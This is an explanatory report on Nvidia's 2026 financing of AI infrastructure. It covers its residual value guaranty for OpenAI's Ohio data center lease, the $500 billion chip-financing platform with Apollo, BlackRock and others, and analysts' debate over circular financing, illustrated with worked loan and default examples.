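Press reports gave several figures for the size of the guarantee. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its commitment to "less than $120 billion". In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put the cap at $105 billion and reported a total of $108.5 billion, which includes $3.5 billion of older guarantees for neoclouds' leases.

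Most of the $145 billion reduction from July's $250 billion figure probably reflects a smaller first phase. Constantin linked the $250 billion to the whole campus, which would have 10 gigawatts of power generation. According to Nvidia (2026), that is enough for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. The July figure therefore works out to about $31 billion per gigawatt of computing, compared with about $25 billion in the signed deal. At the July rate, a guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would have been about $133 billion. By this estimate, four-fifths of the reduction comes from covering only about half the site, and the rest from less generous terms. If Nvidia uses its option on the remaining capacity at the August rate, its maximum exposure will rise to nearly $200 billion.

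Nvidia's guarantee covers each data center only once the building is ready for service, so no part of it was in force when Nvidia signed. SB Energy therefore bears the construction risk. Nvidia's exposure will grow as SB Energy completes each data center and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating or gives SB Energy a letter of credit or similar promise from a highly rated bank. Nvidia redacted the required ratings from the contract it published. If OpenAI prospers, Nvidia will have backed its credit for a few years and may never pay anything.

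### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia does not have to pay just because OpenAI misses a payment. OpenAI first has time to fix the default, and Nvidia may pay on its behalf. If SB Energy then intends to end the lease because neither company has fixed the default, or because OpenAI has become insolvent, Nvidia can choose to take over the lease, pass it to another company, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have SB Energy put the building up for sale, or let the lease end. Nvidia can also put off the decision for up to a year if it covers certain costs in the meantime. SB Energy must draw on OpenAI's security deposit for those costs before asking Nvidia for them, and must also pursue OpenAI's parent company and any insurance.

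If OpenAI abandons a data center and SB Energy recovers less than the lease's "guaranteed minimum value" by leasing it to another tenant or selling it, Nvidia makes up the difference. Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes Nvidia's description of the payment as "generally equal to any shortfall".

| Outcome | SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new tenant pays the same rent | $10 billion | Nothing |
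| A new tenant pays less | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| No tenant comes forward and the building is sold cheaply | $4 billion | $6 billion |

SB Energy can claim at most $105 billion for such shortfalls. Nvidia could spend more if it chose to take over leases, because it would then owe rent as the tenant for the remaining years.

The contract calls this a residual value guaranty, but Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. The buildings' value then determines how much of SB Energy's loss is left for Nvidia to cover. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years and leaves behind worthless buildings, Nvidia owes nothing. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, takes the name at face value, calling the guaranty "a promise about an object, not about a tenant" and comparing it to a car lease. But the guarantor of a car's residual value pays if the car is worth too little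 when the lease ends, even if the driver never missed a payment. Futurum's view that Nvidia has absorbed the tenant risk is closer to the contract.

OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out under the guarantee. That promise would be useful if OpenAI fell behind during a temporary cash shortage and later recovered, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI became insolvent, because Nvidia would then be one of many creditors. Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that it "may not recover amounts promptly or in full".

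### What Nvidia gets in return

OpenAI will use only Nvidia's systems at the site, with limited exceptions. The term of at least 20 years is long compared with the life of a chip, so OpenAI could order new chips for the same buildings several times. When he announced the deal, Jensen Huang said OpenAI could upgrade the site "repeatedly with each new generation". Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the landlord, SB Energy, alongside SoftBank and OpenAI, so the tenant and its chip supplier both own part of it.

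Nvidia estimated that its business with OpenAI could reach about $600 billion of computing systems through 2030, Webull reported. Those systems would total roughly 16 gigawatts, including the rest of the Ohio site. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $160 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts Nvidia is supporting. At its 75% gross margin, Nvidia would make about $120 billion in gross profit on the first round of chips, more than the $105 billion it could have to pay SB Energy.

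By the same arithmetic, a manufacturer can lend where a bank would refuse, and the guarantee looks like a good bet. It is a weaker bet if OpenAI would have bought many of the same chips for another site anyway, because only the extra sales would then result from the guarantee. If OpenAI failed while the first buildings were opening, Nvidia would owe close to the full guaranteed value on those buildings, less whatever SB Energy recovered, and later orders might never come. Someone also still has to finance the chips, which the guarantee doesn't cover and which cost more than the maximum payout on the buildings.

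According to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Huang denied that the deal was circular financing and said Nvidia was using its scale and long-term visibility to help. Colette Kress addressed the charge more directly on the August 26 earnings call, saying, "We know some will call this circular financing" (Fortune, 2026). She argued that the leading AI laboratories had proven technology and "skyrocketing" usage, and that a shortage of computing, not customers, was limiting their growth.

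The deal fits the definition of circular financing that includes a seller's credit as well as its cash, even if Kress is right about demand. Under the contract, SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. Without Nvidia's credit, there would have been no lease on these terms, and so no chip orders for the site. Whether the deal is also unsound depends on whether OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the rent, which neither side could prove in August 2026.

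### Wrong-way risk

Nvidia's promise to rent CoreWeave's spare capacity carries wrong-way risk, because Nvidia would have to honor it when its own business was weak. The same risk is about 17 times as large in Ohio and depends on a single tenant, OpenAI. OpenAI already accounted for a meaningful part of Nvidia's revenue through the cloud companies it rents from. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose those sales just as SB Energy asked for payment, even if the rest of the industry was healthy.

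An OpenAI failure would be worse if falling demand for AI computing caused it, because empty data centers would then be hard to rent or sell. The invented figures below illustrate how much this connection matters.

| | Chance of this happening | Chance that OpenAI defaults | Share of guaranteed value lost after a default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand stays strong | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Demand slumps | 20% | 40% | 60% |

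Adding the expected losses from the two cases gives Nvidia an expected loss of 5.2% of the guaranteed value, or $5.5 billion on $105 billion. Over nine-tenths of this comes from the slump, when most defaults happen and losses are largest. Averaged over both cases, OpenAI has a 12% chance of default and the loss after a default is 20%. Multiplying those averages gives an expected loss of only 2.4%, or $2.5 billion, because it ignores that defaults and large losses tend to occur together.

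Huang responds that other AI laboratories, cloud companies or businesses could take over any capacity OpenAI gave up, because so many developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The State of AI calls this "a genuinely strong argument" but notes that the whole deal depends on it. The argument is strong if OpenAI loses customers to a rival, which would then need more computing, but weak in a general slump, when potential tenants would have spare capacity of their own. If the restriction to Nvidia equipment still applied, it would also rule out tenants that wanted to install other companies' chips.

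Nvidia could afford a large payout in 2026. Its operations generated $74.4 billion in cash in the six months to July, and at that rate it could generate the full $105 billion in less than nine months. It also held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, against debts of $33.5 billion. A lender considering the Ohio project has to ask how much a slump would weaken Nvidia's finances, because it has other commitments that would become more expensive at the same time.

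| Nvidia's commitment | $ billion | Effect of a slump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | 279 | Nvidia pays for parts it may not be able to use |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | 108.5 | More tenants default, and their buildings fetch less |
| Computing capacity from AI clouds | 36 | Fewer other customers rent the capacity |
| Data center leases it expects to pass on | 20 | Fewer companies want to take them over |

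The supply commitments alone had more than doubled in three months, from $119 billion. Nvidia would not have to pay all of this at once, and much of it buys things of value. But the guarantees equal about 28% of a year's revenue at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate, a larger share than at Lucent during the telecoms boom, whose commitments to finance its customers in 2000 were about a fifth of its annual revenue. Nvidia is protected by its profits, which are higher than Lucent's ever were.

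A lender that doubts Nvidia's strength in a slump can buy a credit default swap, which pays out if Nvidia defaults. The swap's price rises as investors come to see Nvidia's debt as riskier. This cost would offset some of the guarantee's benefit to the lender, and SB Energy might have to pay a higher interest rate to compensate.

Nvidia can still limit the risk by leaving the rest of the site to others, since it alone decides whether to support the remaining capacity. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang quit, may be less inclined than he was to expand the guarantee. On her first earnings call as interim chief executive in November, she promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘Business as usual’* (2026).

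## 10 August 2026: the $500 billion plan and how its loans would work

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee covers buildings and power but not chips. On August 10, 2026, a week before it signed the guarantee, Nvidia announced a plan to finance chips with outside capital. It said it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create financing platforms, which are pools of this capital that would fund purchases of its systems. Goldman Sachs is a bank, and the other five mainly invest money for pension funds, insurers and other clients.

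A memorandum of understanding sets out what the parties hope to agree later. In a joint press release, Nvidia (2026) and its partners spoke of raising more than $500 billion "over time", but said the partnerships "remain subject to execution of the final agreements". They named no borrower, interest rate or closing date, and did not divide the total among the six firms. Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI was more specific, yet Nvidia invested $30 billion instead of $100 billion.

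Jensen Huang told CNBC that he had approached only these six firms and that none had turned him down. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* reports that Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, said his firm had been speaking to Nvidia for over a year, though the current version of the plan "really picked up steam over the last month or so".

The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* reported that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 3.2% on August 10, a loss of about $170 billion in market value. The fall came after the Financial Times had reported the talks but before the formal announcement, when investors knew the size of the package but not who would bear its losses. Two days later, Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) described Nvidia's shares as flat. KKR, Apollo and Blackstone had risen, while Alphabet,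 Amazon and the rival chipmaker Broadcom had fallen. Those moves fit a plan that would earn money for finance firms and help smaller companies compete with the largest cloud providers, but two days of share prices are weak evidence.

### What the $500 billion would pay for

The $500 billion is the total the platforms are meant to raise from outside investors, Nvidia wrote in a blog post about the plan. Novinky's *Velcí investoři z Wall Street poskytnou Nvidii deset bilionů na umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report, wrongly says that Nvidia itself would obtain up to that amount. The money is not Nvidia's revenue, does not sit in one fund and is not promised to any one customer. If investors supplied it, much of it would become Nvidia's revenue, because customers would spend it on Nvidia's systems. Some would go elsewhere, since the plan lets customers finance data centers as well as chips,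 as Roytburg (2026) noted in Fortune.

Brush and colleagues reported that executives indicated many deals already in the works would count toward the $500 billion. Nvidia could therefore reach that total without having caused that much lending. The plan adds to demand for chips only where investors would otherwise have refused a loan or charged more for it.

Even so, the target is large. On August 26, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from its newest systems, called Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt of data center. At that price, $500 billion would buy systems for 12.5 gigawatts. She expected neoclouds that use Nvidia's systems to have a combined 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026. The target is also about 25 times the $20 billion of chip-backed loans that analysts had counted at neoclouds over roughly three years. But it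 is less than the nearly $800 billion that the five largest cloud companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

The press release lists AI laboratories, other businesses and AI clouds as possible users. Kress presented the platforms mainly as a way to help the laboratories, which she said were growing "faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". She forecast that Nvidia's total revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, and she expected about a quarter of its business that year to come from laboratories that need its financial backing. If revenue in fiscal 2027 is roughly $400 billion, sales to these laboratories would be about $170 billion in fiscal 2028. The full $500 billion would pay for about three years of sales to them at that rate.

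Nvidia was already helping neoclouds in another way, by committing to rent part of their capacity. Kress explained that lenders usually want one tenant to take a whole data center for many years, whereas neoclouds would rather serve many customers. Nvidia's commitment gives the lender a minimum income without such a tenant. "We're not making loans," she said. The subtitle of the August 10 press release mentions "usage-linked revenue", so Nvidia may hope for a share of the rent from the new platforms, as it does from neoclouds, but it has not explained how it would receive one.

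### One loan from start to finish

Nvidia wanted help turning its chips into "something a bank can lend against", in the words of The Next Web's *Six finance giants back Nvidia’s $500bn plan to fund the AI buildout*. Lenders had already been accepting CoreWeave's chips as collateral since 2023, but Nvidia proposed to make such loans routine and much larger, with most of the money coming from insurers, pension funds and similar investors.

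According to Rigsby's *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push*, Nvidia would first introduce a customer to one of the finance firms. The firm would then independently assess the customer, the demand for its services, its expected cash flow and the future value of the chips. Axios reported that firms would also submit "allocation requests" to Nvidia. These could be for chips, which were scarce, for Nvidia's financial support, or for both.

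The borrower would be a special-purpose vehicle set up to own the chips. A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that such vehicles could issue tens of billions of dollars of debt at a time, through private offerings and bonds, and lease the computing equipment to Nvidia's customers. The first deals were to reach the market within months.

Lenders like these vehicles because they keep the chips away from other companies' creditors. If the customer goes bankrupt, its other creditors have no claim on the chips, because the customer never owned them. If the finance firm gets into difficulty, its creditors should not be able to claim them either. In exchange, the lenders can usually recover their money only from the chips, the lease and any guarantees that come with it. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not use special-purpose vehicles. Under the new plan, it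 would sell to them, although outside investors would fund them.

Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems. Investors lend it $8 billion at 8% interest, and its owners put in the other $2 billion. Nvidia receives the full $10 billion on delivery. An AI laboratory leases the systems for five years at $2.2 billion a year and pays separately for electricity and the building. The vehicle repays $1.2 billion of the loan each year and owes the last $2 billion when the lease ends.

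| Year | Rent, $ billion | Interest | Loan repaid | Left for the owners | Still owed at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 2.0 |

These terms are invented, since nobody has published real ones. If everything goes well, the owners collect about $2.8 billion over five years on the $2 billion they put in, plus whatever the used chips are worth beyond the $2 billion of debt still owed at the end. If the chips are worth only $1.2 billion by then, the lenders are $0.8 billion short even though the customer never missed a payment. A shorter loan with larger repayments would avoid that risk, but the rent would have to be higher.

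Mealha (2026) wrote for Euronews that the arrangement lets technology companies build data centers without putting the cost on their own balance sheets. The $8 billion loan stays off the laboratory's balance sheet because the vehicle owes it. But the laboratory has promised to pay $11 billion in rent, and US accounting rules require companies to record most fixed leases of more than a year as liabilities. The laboratory mainly benefits by not having to find $10 billion at the start. It gains more flexibility only if the lease is short or lets it cancel, and either would increase the lenders' risk.

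The law firm BCLP expects three types of financing to develop. In project finance, lenders rely on income from a single project, which a customer can secure by committing to pay for fixed capacity. In structured finance, they rely on a portfolio of leases and on the value of the equipment when the leases end. In corporate credit, they rely on the promise of a company strong enough to pay whatever happens to the equipment. The example above is closest to structured finance, but a real deal could combine all three. BCLP's *KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026) advises investors to first identify the true source of repayment, because a contract described as a chip loan may in practice depend on one laboratory's promise to pay.

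### If the customer stops paying

Suppose the laboratory fails at the end of the second year, with $5.6 billion still owed. The vehicle owns the chips, but they are installed in a data center that may belong to another company, and a bankruptcy court may delay their return. The chips earn nothing without electricity, cooling and someone to run them. According to BCLP, lenders therefore need to secure in advance control of the account that receives the rent, time to correct a missed payment, the right to step into the customer's contracts, a practical way to replace the operator, and access to the software. They also need enough cash in reserve to cover a period without rent.

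Rigsby reported that Nvidia's proposal deals with part of this problem by having borrowers install systems built to Nvidia's designs, which another operator could take over. A standard design makes it easier to find a new tenant, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will need another data center at that moment.

The vehicle can either sell the chips or lease them again. Suppose a buyer offers $3 billion today. A new tenant would pay $1.1 billion a year, half the old rent, for three years, after which the chips could be sold for $1 billion. Discounted at 8% a year, leasing is worth about $3.6 billion, more than the sale. If the chips first stand idle for six months, leasing is worth only $3.1 billion, barely more than selling now. In all these cases, the lenders recover far less than the $5.6 billion they are owed.

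In its blog post, Nvidia argued that its chips hold their value well. Customers were still renting the A100, a chip from 2020, for commercial work six years later. The price of renting its successor, the H100, for a year rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. These prices are evidence against the assumption by critics that a chip would be almost worthless after three years. But the prices result from a shortage, and lenders are most likely to need a new tenant after it ends. Kress expected supply to remain tight until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. A five-year loan made at the end of 2026 would still have almost four years left at that point.

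Nvidia's own progress also threatens the collateral. On the August call, Kress said that Vera Rubin systems could do 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation and cut the cost of each token, the small unit of text that a model processes, by a factor of 35. Those gains give customers a reason to buy the new system, but they put loans secured by the old one at risk. Electricity is scarce, so a data center owner with room for only one set of machines would rather install newer ones. IBM's lessors lost money this way. Old chips can still be useful when new ones are sold out, and for tasks that do not need the fastest machine. Lenders need to know, as BCLP put it, whether a customer will pay for the capacity when the first lease ends. That depends partly on how much it would cost to move work onto the used machines. Lenders and rating agencies argued about this at length in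 September and October.

### What the six firms would do and earn

The six firms would compete for some of the same deals, but they do not have the same kind of money to offer.

| Firm | What it would contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo | Long-term capital, including money from its retirement insurer, Athene |
| BlackRock | Access to clients who want long-term investments |
| Blackstone | Credit and infrastructure funds, with large holdings of data centers and power |
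| Brookfield | Money and experience for building and running data centers and power plants |
| Goldman Sachs | Sale of the debt to investors, plus money from its asset-management arm |
| KKR | Infrastructure and credit funds, a business that arranges debt, and insurance money |

The firms themselves described most of these contributions in the press release. w.media's *NVIDIA and six finance firms to mobilize over US$ 500 billion* (2026) singled out Blackstone and Brookfield for their data center property and power holdings. Those holdings could matter if a borrower defaults, because a firm that controls a building with electricity has somewhere to install the chips it repossesses.

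Neither Nvidia nor its partners published the fees. A fund manager usually charges clients a percentage of the money it invests for them, and often takes a share of the profit. An insurer keeps the difference between what it earns on a loan and what it owes its policyholders. On a $10 billion loan that pays 7%, an insurer that owes 5% would make $200 million a year before costs and losses. A firm that buys shares in the vehicle instead would receive the returns shown in the owners' column of the loan table, and would lose its money before any lender did. The same firm could do several of these at once through different funds. Axios expected some firms to invest through their insurance arms, others through credit funds, and others with money kept off their balance sheets.

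Goldman is the only bank in the group, so its position is different. Brush and colleagues reported that it wants to be lead bookrunner on the bonds. A lead bookrunner collects investors' orders, helps set the price and earns a fee when the bonds are sold. A fee of half a percent on a $20 billion issue, for example, would be $100 million, and Goldman would keep it even if the borrower later defaulted. Goldman would also earn investment returns on debt placed through its asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4 trillion. In the press release, its chief executive, David Solomon, welcomed the opportunity to "create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute". If such a market develops, Goldman could also profit from trading in it, whatever happens to any single loan.

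Nvidia stresses that the firms will judge each deal independently. They have good reason to be careful, because an insurer owned by Apollo or KKR would lose money on bad loans, and a fund manager with poor results struggles to raise the next fund. But the firms also earn fees on the money they place, which gives them a reason to place a lot of it. The pension funds and other clients who supply the money would bear much of the loss if loans went bad.

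Huang said all the capital would come from third parties, but Nvidia has earlier ties to some of them. It was a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, which KKR's chief executives mentioned as part of their partnership. If Helix invests through the KKR platform, a little of the money could be Nvidia's own. Nvidia also joined BlackRock's AI Infrastructure Partnership as a technical adviser in 2025, according to The Next Web. That group has a target of up to $100 billion including debt, a fifth of the new plan's $500 billion.

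BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told CNBC that the new deals would offer "high credit quality", but Kress said that the laboratories lacked the capacity for investment-grade financing. Both can be right if the loan is much safer than the customer. In the example, if the customer defaulted at the end of the second year, the lenders would lose money only if the chips had lost more than 44% of their cost. Nvidia's support could protect the lenders further. The debt's quality would then depend largely on the resale value of the chips and on Nvidia's credit, and little on the laboratory that pays the rent.

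Some of the debt would probably reach investors through securitization, in which a vehicle pools many loans or leases and sells bonds repaid from the combined payments. Axios expected this to spread the exposure among insurers, pension funds and government investment funds. Pooling protects investors when tenants default for unrelated reasons. In a pool of ten equal leases, each with a 10% chance of default, the chance that at least five default is about 0.16% if the defaults are independent.

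Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump in which each tenant has a 40% chance of failing, and a 2.5% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 10%, but the chance that at least five fail is now about 7%, or 45 times as high. AI laboratories and neoclouds depend on the same demand for computing, and often on each other, so the second calculation is more realistic for them. Adding banks, drug companies and governments to the pool would help because they can pay from other income, but they also need the plan less.

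### The offer to support "up to 25% of an opportunity"

Nvidia wrote that it might offer "residual-value support" for up to a quarter of an opportunity, deciding project by project. This support is a promise to cover part of the loss if used chips are worth less than lenders assumed. Nvidia did not say what counts as an opportunity or what would make it pay.

A quarter of the $500 billion target is $125 billion. Nvidia's blog post gives only the percentage, but Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) attributed the dollar figure to Huang and described it as an option to "backstop" potential deals. The figure is an upper bound, because Nvidia would promise that much only if investors supplied the full $500 billion and Nvidia gave every project the maximum support. Nobody has forecast that Nvidia will get near it.

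How much Nvidia would pay in a default depends on what the 25% means. In the example of the laboratory that fails after two years, the vehicle owes $5.6 billion, so if the chips sell for $3 billion, the lenders are $2.6 billion short. If Nvidia has agreed to cover first losses up to 25% of the systems' original cost, it pays $2.5 billion and the lenders lose $0.1 billion. If it has promised only that the chips will sell for at least 25% of their original cost, or $2.5 billion, it pays nothing and the lenders lose the full $2.6 billion.

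| Chips sell for, $ billion | Lenders' shortfall | Nvidia pays if it covers first losses | Nvidia pays if it guarantees a minimum price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

First-loss cover is much more valuable to lenders in an early default, when the debt is still large. At the end of the lease, a minimum price can cost Nvidia more than first-loss cover. If the chips were worth $1.2 billion when the final $2 billion of debt fell due, first-loss cover would cost Nvidia $0.8 billion. A minimum price of $2.5 billion would cost it $1.3 billion, of which the vehicle's owners would receive $0.5 billion.

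Nvidia has published nothing that makes clear which it meant. It described the support as "limited, residual-value based", which sounds more like a minimum price. Reuters' "backstop" sounds more like cover for losses, and Axios said only "some type of guarantee", but both were paraphrasing Nvidia. One agreement can combine the two. The Ohio contract, signed a week later, promises the landlord a minimum value for the buildings and also caps the total that Nvidia has to pay. Under a chip contract of the same type, with a minimum equal to the outstanding debt and a cap of 25% of cost, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion in the example. If the minimum were 25% of cost, it would pay nothing. The 25% could also apply to the $8 billion loan rather than the cost, which would make it $2 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

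First-loss cover would lower the interest rate. Suppose lenders expect a 5% chance of default each year and a loss like the one above. Without the cover, they would lose 46% of the outstanding loan in a default, so they would need to charge about 2.3 percentage points a year for the risk. With it, they would need to charge about a tenth of a point. If the rate on the $8 billion loan fell by 2 points, the vehicle would save $560 million in interest over five years. For the customer, that could be equivalent to a discount of more than 5% on the systems. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye told Brush and colleagues that the plan "made Nvidia's product cheaper without really cutting GPU prices".

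Support also gives Nvidia a reason to care about the price of used chips. In Murfin and Pratt's model, a manufacturer that bears the loss on its old machines makes fewer new ones. Nvidia would bear at most a quarter of the cost, and only on some deals, so its incentive to make fewer new chips would be weak compared with the profit from a new generation.

That profit lets Nvidia afford the offer. On a $10 billion sale at its 75% gross margin, it earns $7.5 billion of gross profit. If it pays the maximum of $2.5 billion, it still keeps $5 billion. Kress warned in August that the margin would fall to between 72% and 73% in fiscal 2028, which would still leave $4.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

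Paying $125 billion would still be a heavy burden for the company as a whole. Together with the $108.5 billion of guarantees Nvidia already reported, it would come to $233.5 billion, slightly more than the $229 billion of shareholders' equity in its July accounts. If Nvidia supported half of a fully funded plan and had to pay the maximum on a tenth of those deals, it would pay about $6 billion. If a slump raised that share to 40%, it would pay $25 billion while selling fewer chips.

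Nvidia makes money on the sale even if it has to pay the full 25%, so it has little reason to turn away a weak borrower, and the finance firms would have to do that instead. If Nvidia guaranteed only a minimum price, their lenders would have a strong reason to be strict, because they could lose up to $3.1 billion in the example. With first-loss cover, the lenders would lose nothing as long as the chips sold for at least $3.1 billion, so they could be less careful about who rents the chips.

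## August 2026: analysts disagree over whether the plan is circular

Analysts who defended the plan counted on the finance firms to turn away weak borrowers. Before the plan, Nvidia had mostly decided which customers to support, often with its own cash. Under the financing platforms, outsiders would supply the money and assess the borrowers.

| Nvidia's support | Who supplies the cash | Who judges the customer | What Nvidia can lose if the customer fails | What Nvidia gains besides chip sales |
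| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholdings | Nvidia | Nvidia and the other shareholders | Everything it invested | A share of the customer's growth |
| Capacity promises | The neocloud's lenders | Nvidia and those lenders | Rent for capacity it may not need | A share of the neocloud's rental income |
| Guarantees | The landlord's lenders and owners | Nvidia and the landlord | The landlord's shortfall, up to a cap | In Ohio, a site that uses its systems exclusively |
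| Financing platforms | Insurers, pension funds and other outside investors | The finance firms, though Nvidia decides whether to add support | Nothing, unless it supports the deal | Possibly a share of the rent |

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Its capacity promises to neoclouds then stood at $32 billion and its guarantees at up to $118 billion. The three amounts total about $208 billion, less than half the platforms' target. But these amounts were already spent or under contract, whereas the finance firms had signed no deals under the plan when Nvidia announced it.

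Nvidia's closest tie to its customers is the shares it owns in them. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that these shareholdings left Nvidia "double exposed" to a slump. A loan from an insurer adds to that exposure only if Nvidia supports the loan.

### The argument that outside money breaks the circle

In its blog post about the plan, Nvidia itself raised the charge of circular financing and replied, "This initiative is designed to address that concern." Outside institutions would supply the money and decide on each project separately.

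*Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Joseph Moore, who covers Nvidia for Morgan Stanley, thought the plan eased the concern about circularity because third parties would provide most of the capital. Vivek Arya of Bank of America mostly agreed, adding that GPUs are unusually easy to finance because they can move between operators and CUDA software can extend their useful lives. *Nvidia's $500bn AI push reignites circular financing fears* (Anelli, 2026) reports that Matt Britzman of the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown expected the plan to increase worries about circular financing but was somewhat reassured by the outside scrutiny.

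Analysts who say the plan isn't circular are right about the cash. Under the 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have funded about a fifth of OpenAI's purchases from it. If an insurer lends the money and Nvidia promises nothing, the sale isn't circular, even if the loan turns out to be bad. Nvidia's credit is involved only where it adds support for up to 25%.

Nvidia described that limit as much lower than in other arrangements of this kind. Its rival Broadcom had announced a similar plan a few weeks earlier, with Apollo and Blackstone as the main investors, to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for AI laboratories. Broadcom backstopped most of the debt on the first deal, according to Advisor Perspectives, so Nvidia's offer leaves lenders with more of the risk. But Broadcom had already secured $35 billion of financing when it announced its plan, while Nvidia had yet to show that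 lenders would accept a 25% limit.

Investors in Nvidia's debt reacted to how much of the risk Nvidia would bear. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of that debt with credit default swaps rose from about $40,000 at the start of July to a record of nearly $82,000 late that month, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. It eased in August after Jensen Huang explained that outsiders would supply the capital and that Nvidia would limit its support. That was good news for Nvidia's creditors, but it is little evidence of whether the chip loans themselves would be safe.

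Morgan Stanley's credit analysts were more cautious than Moore. They called Nvidia's approach "balance-sheet-as-a-service" and expected its total credit exposure to reach about $200 billion by the end of 2028, according to *Does Nvidia actually have $200 billion of debt?* (Parikh, 2026). They assumed that about $90 billion of this would come from 15 deals like Broadcom's, and $81 billion from Nvidia guaranteeing a minimum rental income on 5 gigawatts of neocloud capacity. They rated the debt neutral instead of negative because nobody could yet measure the exposure. They also calculated that Nvidia's peak debt would have to roughly double again before a downgrade came close. Both views can be correct, because outsiders may supply most of the money while Nvidia's promises keep growing.

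On the August earnings call, Arya said Nvidia's commitments and guarantees added up to about $500 billion. That matches the plan's target only by coincidence, as more than half of his total was for supplies such as memory chips. He asked how much cash would fall due in fiscal 2028. Colette Kress addressed only the supplies, but a schedule in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that, for fiscal 2028, Nvidia had committed $3 billion to share purchases and $6 billion to renting capacity from AI clouds, together little more than 1% of the revenue it expected. New deals would add to this, and the schedule leaves out guarantees, which cost nothing until a customer fails.

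### How independent the lenders would be

A finance firm's right to refuse a borrower matters only if the firm has a reason to use it, which depends on how much the firm would lose on a bad loan.

In the earlier example, the laboratory fails after two years, still owing $5.6 billion on chips that sell for $3 billion. Before making the loan, the lenders estimated a 5% chance of default each year, but a more careful check would have put it at 20%. The table shows how much that mistake adds to their expected annual loss.

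| Nvidia's support | Lenders' loss after a default | Yearly cost of the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.6 billion | $390 million |
| Nvidia pays a quarter of the lenders' loss | $1.95 billion | $290 million |
| Nvidia covers first losses, up to 25% of the chips' original cost | $0.1 billion | $15 million |

A lender with $390 million a year at stake can afford a large team of analysts. If Nvidia pays a quarter of every loss, the lender keeps three-quarters of its usual incentive to be careful. But if Nvidia covers first losses, the lender has very little reason to care who the borrower is, unless it fears that the chips will sell for much less than $3 billion. If they sold for $2 billion, misjudging the borrower would cost the lender $165 million a year. The terms of Nvidia's support therefore matter more for lenders' independence than the 25% figure.

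Most banks have only "a nascent understanding" of what AI computing costs to run and who will pay for it, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, so they look for a financially strong customer or a backstop. There are also few good indexes of GPU rental prices, though SemiAnalysis has a reason to stress this gap because it publishes one. Private credit and private equity firms made most of the early loans to large neoclouds, so Apollo and Blackstone should know more than a typical bank. Many of the pension funds and insurers that would buy the debt from them probably know less.

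Some of the firms could pass the risk on. Advisor Perspectives reported that Apollo was expanding a business that sells other investors parts of the loans it makes. A firm that sells a loan soon after making it keeps the fee, and a later default mainly damages its reputation.

The firms also wanted Nvidia's scarce chips, and they would submit requests to Nvidia for each deal. A firm that kept rejecting customers Nvidia wanted to help might worry about its place in the queue for chips, especially as JPMorgan was already discussing how it could take part. No one has reported that Nvidia pressured a lender this way. The best evidence of the firms' independence would be that they had refused some customers and made some loans without any support from Nvidia, but in August there were no loans to examine.

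### Lower interest as a price cut

Felix Wang of Hedgeye said the plan made Nvidia's product cheaper without a real cut in GPU prices. He told Brush and colleagues that it also "makes future demand more sensitive to credit conditions". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's 25% support "in a certain sense, a price cut".

To calculate the cut, suppose a customer borrows the full price of $10 billion of chips and repays the loan in five equal annual payments. For a loan *L* at interest rate *r*, each payment is *L* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵).

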